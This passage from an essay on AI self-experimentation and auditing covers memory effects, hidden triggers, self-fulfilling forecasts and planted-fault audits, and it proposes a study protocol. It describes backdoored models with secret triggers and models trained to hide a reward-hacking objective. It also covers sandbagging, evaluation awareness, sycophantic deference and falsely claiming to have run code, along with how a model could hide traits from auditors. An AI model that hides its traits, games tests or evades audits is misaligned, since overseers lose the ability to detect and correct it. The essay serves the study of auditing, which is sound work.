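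Bronder makes no claim about GLM's character and doesn't expect effects of the same size elsewhere. The study covers one player model, one model in the supporting roles and one fictional world, and many of the individual worlds came from the same template. Claude Fable 5 did much of the analysis and writing, although models from other developers rechecked the main counts. The results are best read as a warning that details of this kind can have large effects. An investigator can check for such effects by varying the details.

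### Findings in memory

Some agents keep notes that the software loads into later sessions. If a model records that it gives in to experts too easily, the note will be part of the prompt the next time it talks to an expert.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) examined how long such influences last. An agent built on GPT-4.1 mini began with a self-description with instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with instructions to be brief and decisive, then gave the agent a series of interactions in which users preferred speed and confidence. The agent decided which interactions to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original self-description but left the memory in place.

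The agent then advised on five workplace problems, such as whether to install a security patch when information was incomplete. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly its answers showed the brief, decisive style:

| Self-description | Memory | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

Tallam measured how much of the change remained after restoring the original description:

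(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change remained. But the experiment used only five problems and a judge from the same developer as the subject. Because no condition combined the original description with unrelated memories, the remaining change might have come from what the agent remembered or just from having more text in its prompt.

A follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the second explanation more plausible. This time the memory was a fixed list of 50 general technical questions and answers, none of them about being decisive. Tallam measured the distance in meaning between each answer and the one given under the original description with no memory. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance was 0.153 with the edited description alone and 0.149 with the original description restored and the memory kept. For Haiku, the distances were 0.130 and 0.145.

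Restoring the description therefore hardly brought the answers closer to the original ones, even though the memory was irrelevant. Tallam accepts that this follow-up can't separate a lasting influence from the general effect of changing the prompt. The follow-up also compared the original answers only with themselves, so it doesn't show how much two answers to the same prompt normally differ.

Neither experiment stored the results of a self-study, so the effect of a stored finding is conjecture. A note that the model gives in to experts might make it more resistant to them, or might act as an instruction to keep giving in. In either case, a second study that loaded the note wouldn't be an independent replication of the first. An investigator can avoid this by running copies with a fresh context and no access to the note, and can measure the note's effect by comparing them with copies that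 load it.

### Findings in the next model's training data

A finding could also influence later models through their training data. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 partly on public web pages collected up to July 2025 and partly on data Anthropic generated itself. Published papers and transcripts of self-experiments could both reach a later model this way. That model might then learn to repeat the finding, behave according to it, or both.

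There is good evidence that training can teach a model what to say about itself. In Šekrst's study, for instance, OLMo learned from example conversations to deny having feelings. A future model might similarly learn from published results that models in its family give in to experts, whether or not it does so itself.

Training that changes what a model says about itself can also change how it behaves, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning study. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train it directly to behave better, but its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" were active inside the model in those situations, and removing the corresponding directions largely undid the improvement.

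These results show that such an influence is possible, but not that a few published findings would have a similar effect. A developer who chooses training examples for a purpose can make them far more concentrated than a few papers among billions of documents. Tallam imagines a further step, in which retraining an agent on its own outputs gradually confirms its picture of itself. This is also conjecture, because his experiments changed only the agent's prompt and memory.

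Researchers could test this more directly with a small open model. They could train one copy on ordinary text plus reports that models like it give in to experts, and another on the same text plus equally long reports about something else. They would then measure what each copy says about experts and how often it gives in to them. If only the statements differed, the reports would have taught the model a description of the behaviour without changing the behaviour itself.

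Training may also teach a model to recognise tests. Anthropic doesn't fully understand where Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness came from, but expects it is related to safety training on behaviours similar to those in some of the tests. If so, training against a fault may make the next test for that fault easier to recognise. Reusing published prompts could have the same effect, since a later model may have seen them in training. Bronder released the code and game logs but held back some of the worlds so that they could still be used to test future models.

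## What can a model not find out by experimenting on itself?

Even a self-experiment that avoids all the errors described so far can leave some questions open. More trials or better access would remove the practical limits, but others are limits of principle and remain however many copies of itself the model runs. Outside investigators face most of these limits too.

| Hard to find out | Kind of limit | Does an outside investigator share it? |
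|---|---|---|
| Whether a very rare behaviour exists | Practice | Yes, but a developer may also have real conversations to search |
| What an unknown trigger does | Practice | Partly, since the training data or weights may reveal the trigger |
| What the subject will do after reading the forecast | Principle, in some cases | Yes, if the outsider reveals the forecast |
| Whether the model lacks a trait it would hide | Principle, if the model is the only witness | Partly, since the subject may hide the trait from outsiders too |
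| Why the model acts as it does, and whether it has experiences | Principle, if behaviour is the only evidence | Yes, though internal evidence may help |
| How other versions and set-ups behave | Practice, or principle for future versions | Yes |

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Suppose a model runs 3,000 independent trials and never sees the behaviour it is looking for. If the behaviour has a true rate of p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

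(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

At that rate, ten million conversations would contain 10,000 cases. That might not matter if the behaviour were a clumsy apology, but it would matter a great deal if it were deleting users' files. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials. That may be feasible for one-line replies but not for tasks that take an agent several hours.

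The trials also have to be independent. If the model ran 30 prompts 100 times each, and the behaviour always occurs with some prompts and never with others, the study has only 30 useful trials, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. Even with 3,000 independent trials, a scorer that misses half the cases would double the bound to about 0.2%.

Someone with access to the weights can sometimes compute the probability of a particular word instead of sampling. This doesn't help much with a behaviour like deleting files, which can be done in too many ways to list.

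### Behaviour with an unknown trigger

A behaviour can be common in certain circumstances and still never appear in a study, because none of the prompts contains the trigger.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) created such a behaviour by fine-tuning GPT-4o to play a game in which it tries to make the user say a secret word without saying the word itself. The word depended on a made-up "SEP region code" in the user's message. It was "bark" if the code began with 392 and "ring" if the code began with 718.

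The main difficulty for a model testing itself is knowing what to vary. On ordinary prompts, it would have no reason to mention a SEP region code. If it knew to try random six-digit codes, one in 1,000 would begin with 392, and 3,000 trials would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Betley and colleagues also asked the models whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Models with the trigger gave "yes" an average probability of 0.95. Control models, trained on the same data except that the code was unrelated to the word, gave it 0.75.

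The models with the trigger could not say what it was. When Betley and colleagues asked, for instance, which code the user would have if the model wanted them to say "bark", the answers were no better than guesses. Betley and colleagues attribute this to the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned to get from A to B cannot get from B to A. Training had taught these models only to go from a code to a word.

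Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden trigger and that these probabilities are how often a model answers "yes":

odds after "yes" = (1/99) × (0.95/0.75), a probability of about 1.3%

odds after "no" = (1/99) × (0.05/0.25), a probability of about 0.2%

The "yes" is almost uninformative, while the "no" is fairly reassuring. Betley and colleagues point out that someone could train a model to hide such knowledge, but they did not test this. Ordinary models may answer "yes" less often than the controls did, which would make a "yes" more informative.

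### Forecasts that the subject reads

Suppose a model forecasts which of two answers a copy of itself will give, then shows the forecast to the copy, which always gives the other answer. No definite forecast can be right in this case, however much computing power the model has.

Rummens and Cuypers suggest that such limits on prediction arise because a prediction is one of the causes of what happens next. Syrakos, in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, concludes more modestly that nobody can predict their own action while acting to disprove the prediction.

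A forecast that gives a probability may still be right. Suppose the model tells its copies that they have a probability p of abandoning a correct answer, and that they give in less often when p is higher. Their actual rate is:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If the model announces 0, the copies give in 90% of the time, and if it announces 1, they give in 30% of the time. The forecast is right when the announced and actual rates are equal:

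0.9 − 0.6p = p

p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625

Copies that read a forecast of 56.25% will therefore give in 56.25% of the time.

At least one such forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that the rate never jumps as the forecast changes. The actual rate can't be below 0 when the forecast is 0 or above 1 when the forecast is 1. A graph of f therefore starts on or above the line where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's work on election polls used a more general theorem to show that correct public forecasts of social events are possible.

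A correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters would need to know exactly how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast. A model studying itself is in a better position than a pollster, who can't rerun an election, because it can show different forecasts to different fresh-context copies of itself and measure the response to each.

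John Barrow criticized Simon's argument on the grounds that the theorem does not apply to discrete choices, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) also argues that Simon misused it. A copy's answer is a discrete choice, but the probability of that answer can vary smoothly with the forecast, so Barrow's objection is weaker here. The probability could still jump. For example, if copies give in 90% of the time when the forecast is below 50%, and 20% of the time otherwise, no forecast is right.

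Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy doesn't ensure that it announces a self-consistent forecast, even when one exists, according to *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. In the example above, suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the copy gives in and 0 if it doesn't. The self-consistent forecast, 0.5625, has an expected penalty of 0.2461. A forecast of 0.545 makes the copies give in 57.3% of the time and has an expected penalty of 0.2455. The second forecast is slightly wrong but scores better because it makes the copies' behaviour a little more predictable.

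All these problems disappear if the copy never sees the forecast. The copy's rate then doesn't depend on p, so the model can estimate it like any other rate, even though the forecaster and the copy have the same weights.

### A trait the model would hide

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model has some unwelcome trait, and the only evidence is the model's own statements and experiments. The argument against relying on this evidence goes as follows:

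1. A model without the trait will usually report that it lacks it.
2. A model that has the trait and is disposed to hide it will also report that it lacks it.
3. If the model also designs, scores and interprets the tests, the same disposition can affect those too.
4. Evidence that would look the same in both cases can't show which one is true.

Evidence that the model lacks the trait therefore can't come only from the model itself. Asking the model whether it is hiding something doesn't help, because a model that is hiding something would deny that too.

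This doesn't show that any particular model is hiding anything, and a denial still has some value. Suppose 5% of models have the trait and would admit it, 5% have it and would hide it, and 90% don't have it. A denial rules out the first group:

P(trait given denial) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

The probability falls from 10% to 5.3%, but it will stay there however many more times the model denies having the trait.

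The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because hiding a trait throughout a study could be difficult. A copy with a fresh context has no information about what the experimenter is trying to hide, so it would have to recognise the test on its own, and some copies might fail. The experimenter would then have to explain away or omit those failures. An investigator can't rely on such mistakes, but is more likely to catch them by choosing the tests, scoring the replies independently and comparing the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

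A model's admission that it has a trait may deserve more weight than a denial. Courts sometimes treat statements against the speaker's own interest as more credible, because people seldom invent things that harm them. This reasoning applies to models only if those without the trait rarely claim to have it. Betley and colleagues' control models did not meet this condition, since they gave a probability of 0.75 to having an unusual dependence that their training had not created.

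It is also hard to know what is against a model's interest. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, imagine a system without feelings that says it will be sad unless the user helps it with a task. Saying this could be an effective way of getting help, even though it may sound like an admission of weakness.

### Motives and experiences

Suppose copies of a model give in to professors more often than to other users. They might be treating expertise as evidence, avoiding conflict, or imitating conversations in which people defer to professors. Further tests can help to distinguish these explanations, but each test may leave several that fit the results. For example, if the copies also give in to a history professor who disputes a chemistry answer, they are probably not weighing relevant expertise, but they could still be avoiding conflict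 or imitating those conversations.

Whether a model has experiences is harder still to test. A model can learn to describe pain from people's descriptions of it, just as Gemini described reading its poem aloud. Perez and Long agree that current reports of this kind are unreliable, but propose a way to make them more informative:

1. Train the model to answer questions about itself that researchers can check, such as whether it can access the internet or how it would answer a certain question.
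2. Test it on other kinds of checkable questions about itself, to see whether the ability carries over.
3. Ask it about pain, desires and consciousness, using many different wordings.

Perez and Long want the model to learn to consult its internal states, so they want to stop it from getting the answers in other ways, such as reading about itself in its training data. They also advise against letting it generate many outputs and draw conclusions about itself from them, as a model does in a self-experiment. Those conclusions may be correct, but an outsider could draw them from the same outputs.

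Descriptions of human experience in the training data could still influence the answers in the last step. Perez and Long suggest removing such text, or labelling each training example by whether it is likely to distort self-reports and then putting the "non-distorting" label in front of the questions. Researchers would also avoid rewarding or penalising claims about experience during later training.

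To measure the effect of training a model to answer questions about itself, they would compare it with a control model. The control would learn from similar questions that aren't about itself, such as the average accuracy on a maths test instead of its own accuracy. Suppose the first model says it is conscious 30% of the time and the control says so 20% of the time:

odds ratio = (0.30/0.70) / (0.20/0.80) ≈ 1.7

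A ratio above 1 would suggest that something the model learned about itself makes it more likely to claim consciousness. Perez and Long would give the claim more weight if it also persisted across slightly different versions of the model, withstood contrary arguments and matched plausible internal signs. Someone who has stubbed a toe still believes it hurts after hearing an argument that people feel no pain. But a model might also keep making the claim for other reasons, such as having been trained on it many times.

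The proposal is weakest in the move from its second step to its third. Researchers can check whether an ability to answer questions about accuracy carries over to questions about internal processes, but they can't check whether it carries over to pain. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to doubt that it would. A model could learn a separate mechanism for each task, so training it to notice one kind of internal state might not help it notice another.

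The essay also notes that "I" in a model's training text almost always refers to someone else. A model could therefore have access to its own states without treating them as relevant to what "I" says in a conversation. According to the essay, it is still feasible to train models to introspect deliberately. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that even the first step may be difficult, since after training, three small models were on average no better than a simple rule at predicting most aspects of their own behaviour.

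Another problem, which Perez and Long raise themselves, is that the training could create the state it is meant to detect. On some theories, representing one's own internal states is part of what makes a system conscious. If the training can add consciousness but not remove it, a reliable "no" afterwards would still be evidence that the original model wasn't conscious, but a "yes" might be true only of the trained model. None of this would persuade someone who believes that only living things can be conscious.

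### Other versions, prompts and tools

Betley and colleagues gave some of their models two goals, and the system prompt determined which one the model pursued. In half of these models, the default assistant tried to make the user say "ring". When the prompt told the model to simulate "Quanta-Lingua", an invented name, it tried to make the user say "bark" instead. A model that studied itself using only the default prompt would never have found the second goal, however many copies of itself it ran.

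Perez and Long note that a model might truthfully report a state under one prompt and truthfully deny it under another, because the state itself might depend on the prompt. Contradictory self-reports are therefore not always a sign of unreliability, but an investigator would need other evidence to tell whether the state changed or the reports are unreliable.

An investigator can test several set-ups, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Three versions of a model, ten system prompts and five sets of tools make 150 combinations, which would take 45,000 trials at 300 trials each. An investigator also can't test a version that doesn't exist yet. If a behaviour has stayed much the same across several versions, it is reasonable to expect it in the next one, but a change in training could remove it or make it worse.

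## What must a self-study show before it counts as evidence?

A result is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some fault, and that a model without the fault passes an audit 95% of the time. If a faulty model would pass 60% of the time, a pass tells us this:

P(fault given pass) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 13.6%

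If a faulty model would pass only 10% of the time, the same pass is worth much more:

P(fault given pass) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

Both audits would report no faults. They differ only in their miss rate, the share of faulty models that pass, and nobody can calculate that rate by auditing a model whose faults are unknown.

The false-alarm rate matters most when a model fails. With the first audit, a model that fails has a 67% chance of having the fault. If 30% of sound models failed instead of 5%, that chance would be 25%.

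### Planting a fault to test the audit

To measure a miss rate, researchers need models with known faults, so they train the faults in. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around one such model. A team invented 52 biases that a reward model (the program that scores replies during training) might have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model. The team also trained it not to admit this aim.

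Four other teams, who knew none of this, then investigated the model. Three of them worked out what was wrong, and on one of those teams a single researcher found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed. Its position is the closest to self-study, since a model that can only send prompts to copies of itself can't search its training data either. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from one model and four teams, partly because a real fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it.

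One planted fault isn't enough to estimate a miss rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 faults in four ways, making 56 models. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its fault, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another model write many passages of plain text for the target to continue. The miss rates were therefore 64.5% and 42%. With those rates, a model that passed in the example above would have a 14.5% or 10% chance of having the fault.

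The agent's success varied widely between faults, which averages like these don't show. One of the 14 faults, "Defer-To-Users", makes a model agree with users who are wrong, which is close to the running example. The agent found it in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read Petri's conversations with the model. But those conversations made the agent worse at finding a fault related to animal welfare, which it identified in 60 runs without them and 37 with them. An investigator who wants to rule out sycophancy therefore needs the miss rate for sycophancy itself. Even the 64 runs are less informative than they look, because they cover only four models, with 16 runs each.

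These searches were open-ended, and some misses happened because the agents didn't think of the right explanation. For example, one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. A study that tests for one named disposition avoids this problem, so it should miss less often, but it can't find a fault that nobody has named.

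### False alarms and faulty tests

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and its agent knows this, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a blind game. With 160 person-hours, its auditors classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

An audit of a faulty model can also raise a false alarm by reporting the wrong fault. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested add-ons that make a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour. Of seven planted behaviours, an existing add-on missed some completely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own add-on detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports. Both add-ons would have scored too high if any reported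 behaviour had counted as a detection.

Both error rates depend on the auditor's instructions. In one of Dong's studies of scientific code, the auditor was first given the whole problem as its task, and later, for the same programs, only the step that the code had to perform.

| Task given to the auditor | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
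| One step | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |

With the second prompt, the auditor caught fewer defects, but each flag was stronger evidence of a defect. Researchers therefore shouldn't quote error rates measured with one prompt for an audit that used another.

The test models need checking too. Dong found that some supposedly clean items contained real defects, accidentally introduced while building the study, so some of the auditor's "false alarms" were correct. Conversely, an item meant to contain a planted fault may not have one. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened AuditBench models before using them, applying criteria fixed in advance, and kept seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

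Measuring a miss rate well also takes many planted models. If an audit catches 18 of 20, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 30%. In the opening example, the chance of a fault after a pass could then be anywhere from 0.7% to 7%.

### Do results on planted faults carry over to natural ones?

Planted faults can leave traces that natural ones don't. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an auditor who can read the model's activations may find the word by looking for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. This method wouldn't work for the natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied, because their cause was usually in the prompt. They suggest this explains why tools that had found planted faults didn't help predict natural behaviour.

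In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models. One quirk was mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Even so, the methods differed greatly in how easily tools that read or alter activations could reveal the quirk. Mixing the quirk into part of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural habit arises, often made it harder to find. Miss rates measured on conventionally planted faults may therefore be too low.

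They could also be too high. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026, *How to train your model organism*) found that planting a fault in a model can damage it. One published set of models, trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, kept only 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. When Wang and colleagues examined 19 models with the quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a simple tool for reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). An auditor that does poorly on a damaged model might therefore do better on a healthy one with the same fault.

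A self-study that only sends prompts can't use most of these tools, but how the faults are planted affects prompting too. Averaged across all the tools in AuditBench, the agent found 51.3% of the faults in the easiest group of models to audit and 22.2% in the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 faults.

Some methods have worked on both kinds of fault. Kane and colleagues trained a small fraction of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a behaviour, expecting a model with a hidden tendency towards it to learn it faster. This distinguished five models with planted faults from matched controls, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Training 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% of the level of this behaviour that full training produced. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts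 and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive earlier search had not found in Qwen. These results are encouraging, but Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and the method requires permission to train the model.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that agents tested on planted faults also found notable behaviour in real models. These findings show that the agents can catch faults that nobody planted, but they don't show what share the agents miss. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and it suspected there was more.

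An audit should at least be able to catch planted faults. If it misses most planted sycophancy, a passing result gives little reason to believe that a model isn't sycophantic. Even an audit that catches nearly all sycophancy planted by several methods may do worse on sycophancy that arises naturally.

### A protocol for self-studies

Most errors in self-studies make the expected result likely even if the claim is false. Each step below prevents one such error.

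| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim as a rate and say where it applies | A claim too vague to fail |
| 2. Fix the predictions and analysis beforehand | Picking the analysis that gives the preferred answer |
| 3. Isolate the subjects | Copies responding to the hypothesis, to stored findings or to each other |
| 4. Score blind, by code where possible | A scorer that favours the hypothesis or shares the subject's standards |
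| 5. Include dummy and observer baselines | Mistaking predictable behaviour for self-knowledge |
| 6. Test on held-out cases | Confirming a hypothesis with the replies that suggested it |
| 7. Have another developer's model and people repeat the study | Errors that come from shared training |
| 8. Release all the runs | Reporting only the runs that worked |

Setting the decision rules before an experiment is useful only if readers can verify that it happened. For one series of games, Bronder saved the rules in a version-control system 18 seconds before the games began, and the logs recorded which version of the files the games used. Researchers' predictions do sometimes fail under such rules. Bronder had predicted that different narrative voices would affect the player's claims in a certain order, and they didn't. Five of Dong's registered hypotheses also failed under the rules set for them.

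### The protocol applied to dropped answers

*All the numbers in this example are illustrative.* Suppose a model runs a pilot study on 100 exam questions and notices that its copies often drop correct answers when a user objects. It writes down this claim:

> At temperature 1, with no system prompt, an objection without a reason makes the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to drop a correct answer to a multiple-choice exam question.

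It then collects 400 new questions that it has answered correctly and continues each conversation in two fresh-context copies. The user objects in one copy and sends a neutral message of similar length in the other. Both conversations end with a request for a final answer, which can be a letter or "unsure" (a third option made a large difference in Bronder's game). Under the plan, which is set in advance, "unsure" counts as dropping the answer.

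Under the plan, the claim is supported if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above 10 points, refuted if the whole interval lies below 10, and undecided otherwise.

| Dropped after an objection | Dropped after a neutral message | Difference | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 of 400 | 24 of 400 | 20 points | 15 to 25 | Supported |
| 64 of 400 | 20 of 400 | 11 points | 7 to 15 | Undecided |
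| 36 of 400 | 20 of 400 | 4 points | 0.5 to 7.5 | Refuted |

In the last row, objections do seem to have a small effect. Someone free to choose the claim after seeing the results would probably report this effect as a discovery, but it refutes the claim the model actually made.

The intervals treat the 400 questions as independent, which would be wrong if the study used only 20 wordings of the objection and the effect depended mostly on the wording. To account for this, the model can report the rate for each wording and calculate the interval by resampling wordings instead of questions.

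Code can do all the scoring here because it only has to compare letters. If the replies were open-ended, a blinded scorer could still tell from an apology which copies had received an objection, so it would help to show the scorer only the part of each reply that states the answer. In Bronder's study, the first scorer worked from shuffled files with neutral names and recorded its verdicts before learning which condition each file came from.

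A self-study needs baselines if it is also meant to show that the model can predict where it gives in. Before the main run, the model could predict how often it will give in on each of eight school subjects. Its predictions could then be compared with those of a dummy predictor that uses the pilot's overall rate for every subject, and those of another model given the pilot records. If either baseline did as well as the model, the predictions would not be evidence of self-knowledge, though the measured rates would still be valid.

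The 400 questions and the 20 wordings must not come from the pilot. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies from its searches for misbehaviour, because it looks for interesting failures and often fits details of the scenarios to the models under study. The rate in the model's pilot is probably too high for the same reasons.

For the replication, another developer's model receives the claim and the decision rule, but chooses its own questions and writes its own objections. Rerunning the original prompts would check the counting but repeat any flaw in the questions. People read a random sample of 200 conversations without seeing the code's labels, and check that the answer key is right and the objections contain no reasons. The finding has replicated if the new interval also lies entirely above 10 points.

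A refutation needs one more check, because the test might be unable to detect the behaviour. The investigator can run the same conversations on a version of the model trained to abandon a quarter of its correct answers after an objection, and on a control version trained on unrelated text. If the test finds no difference between the two, then finding little sycophancy in the original model is weak evidence that little exists.

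The release should contain the pilot, all the wordings (including any the model abandoned) and every failed run. Without these, readers can't tell whether the 400 questions were the first attempt or the fifth.

### What may be claimed at each stage

A study can stop before the last step and still be useful if its claims match what it has done.

| What the study has done | If it finds the behaviour | If it doesn't |
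|---|---|---|
| Asked the model about itself | A lead worth testing | Almost nothing |
| Run copies, with a control, on cases chosen along the way | The behaviour occurred at this rate on these prompts | It was rare or absent on these prompts |
| Fixed the plan, then tested new cases with blinded scoring | The objection causes an effect of about this size, within the stated scope | Any effect is probably smaller than the stated threshold, within the same scope |
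| Had another developer's model and people repeat it | A replicated causal finding, within the same scope | A replicated upper limit, within the same scope |

The design supports the causal claim in the third row because only the user's message differs between the two groups. A study that compared conversations where users happened to object with ones where they didn't would support only a claim of correlation, however many people repeated it.

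The last column applies to a single named behaviour. The much broader claim that a model has no serious faults requires a miss rate measured on many kinds of planted fault. None of the rows supports a claim about why the model gives in or how its next version will behave.

### Does full independence cost too much?

A developer might object that few self-studies can meet all these requirements. Outside researchers may not have access to an unreleased model, sharing it could expose trade secrets, and a newer version may replace the model before anyone finishes a replication. If self-studies had to meet the highest standard, many useful ones would never happen.

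Most of the steps take little time or money, though. Writing down the claim and the decision rule takes an hour or two. Fresh contexts, held-out questions and dummy predictors add almost nothing to the time or the bill, and releasing the logs is usually easy once someone has removed any private data. Running the copies is also cheap. Karvonen and colleagues put a complete investigation of one behaviour at $1–2 with Claude Opus as the investigator, and at less than a tenth of that with Qwen3.5-397B. At the Opus prices they quote, the 800 conversations in the example would cost about $22 if each used 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

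Repeating the study with another developer's model would roughly double the cost. Human checking is slower, but checking only a sample keeps the time reasonable. Bronder's human judge took about three and a half hours to make 69 difficult rulings. At that pace, 200 rulings would take about ten hours, and checking exam questions should be quicker.

The objection is strongest for planted faults and for replication on unreleased models. Planting faults requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, and building a good set of test models takes considerable work. Sheshadri and colleagues have published a set, so an investigator can measure an auditor's miss rate without training new models. But those models come from the Llama and Qwen families, and the auditor may miss more faults in a model that shares its own training.

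How much independence a self-study needs depends on what the finding will be used for. A developer deciding whether to investigate a habit further can act on the second row of the table. Releasing a powerful model because its audit found nothing requires far more independence. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argued in an essay that release decisions will depend more heavily on such audits as models become more capable and better at evading detection. Its author was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year later.

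When new versions of a model come out often, an expensive replication on any one version is harder to justify, but a reusable test is more valuable. Once the questions, controls and scoring code exist, testing the next version costs little more than the model calls. The developer would still need to keep some questions private.
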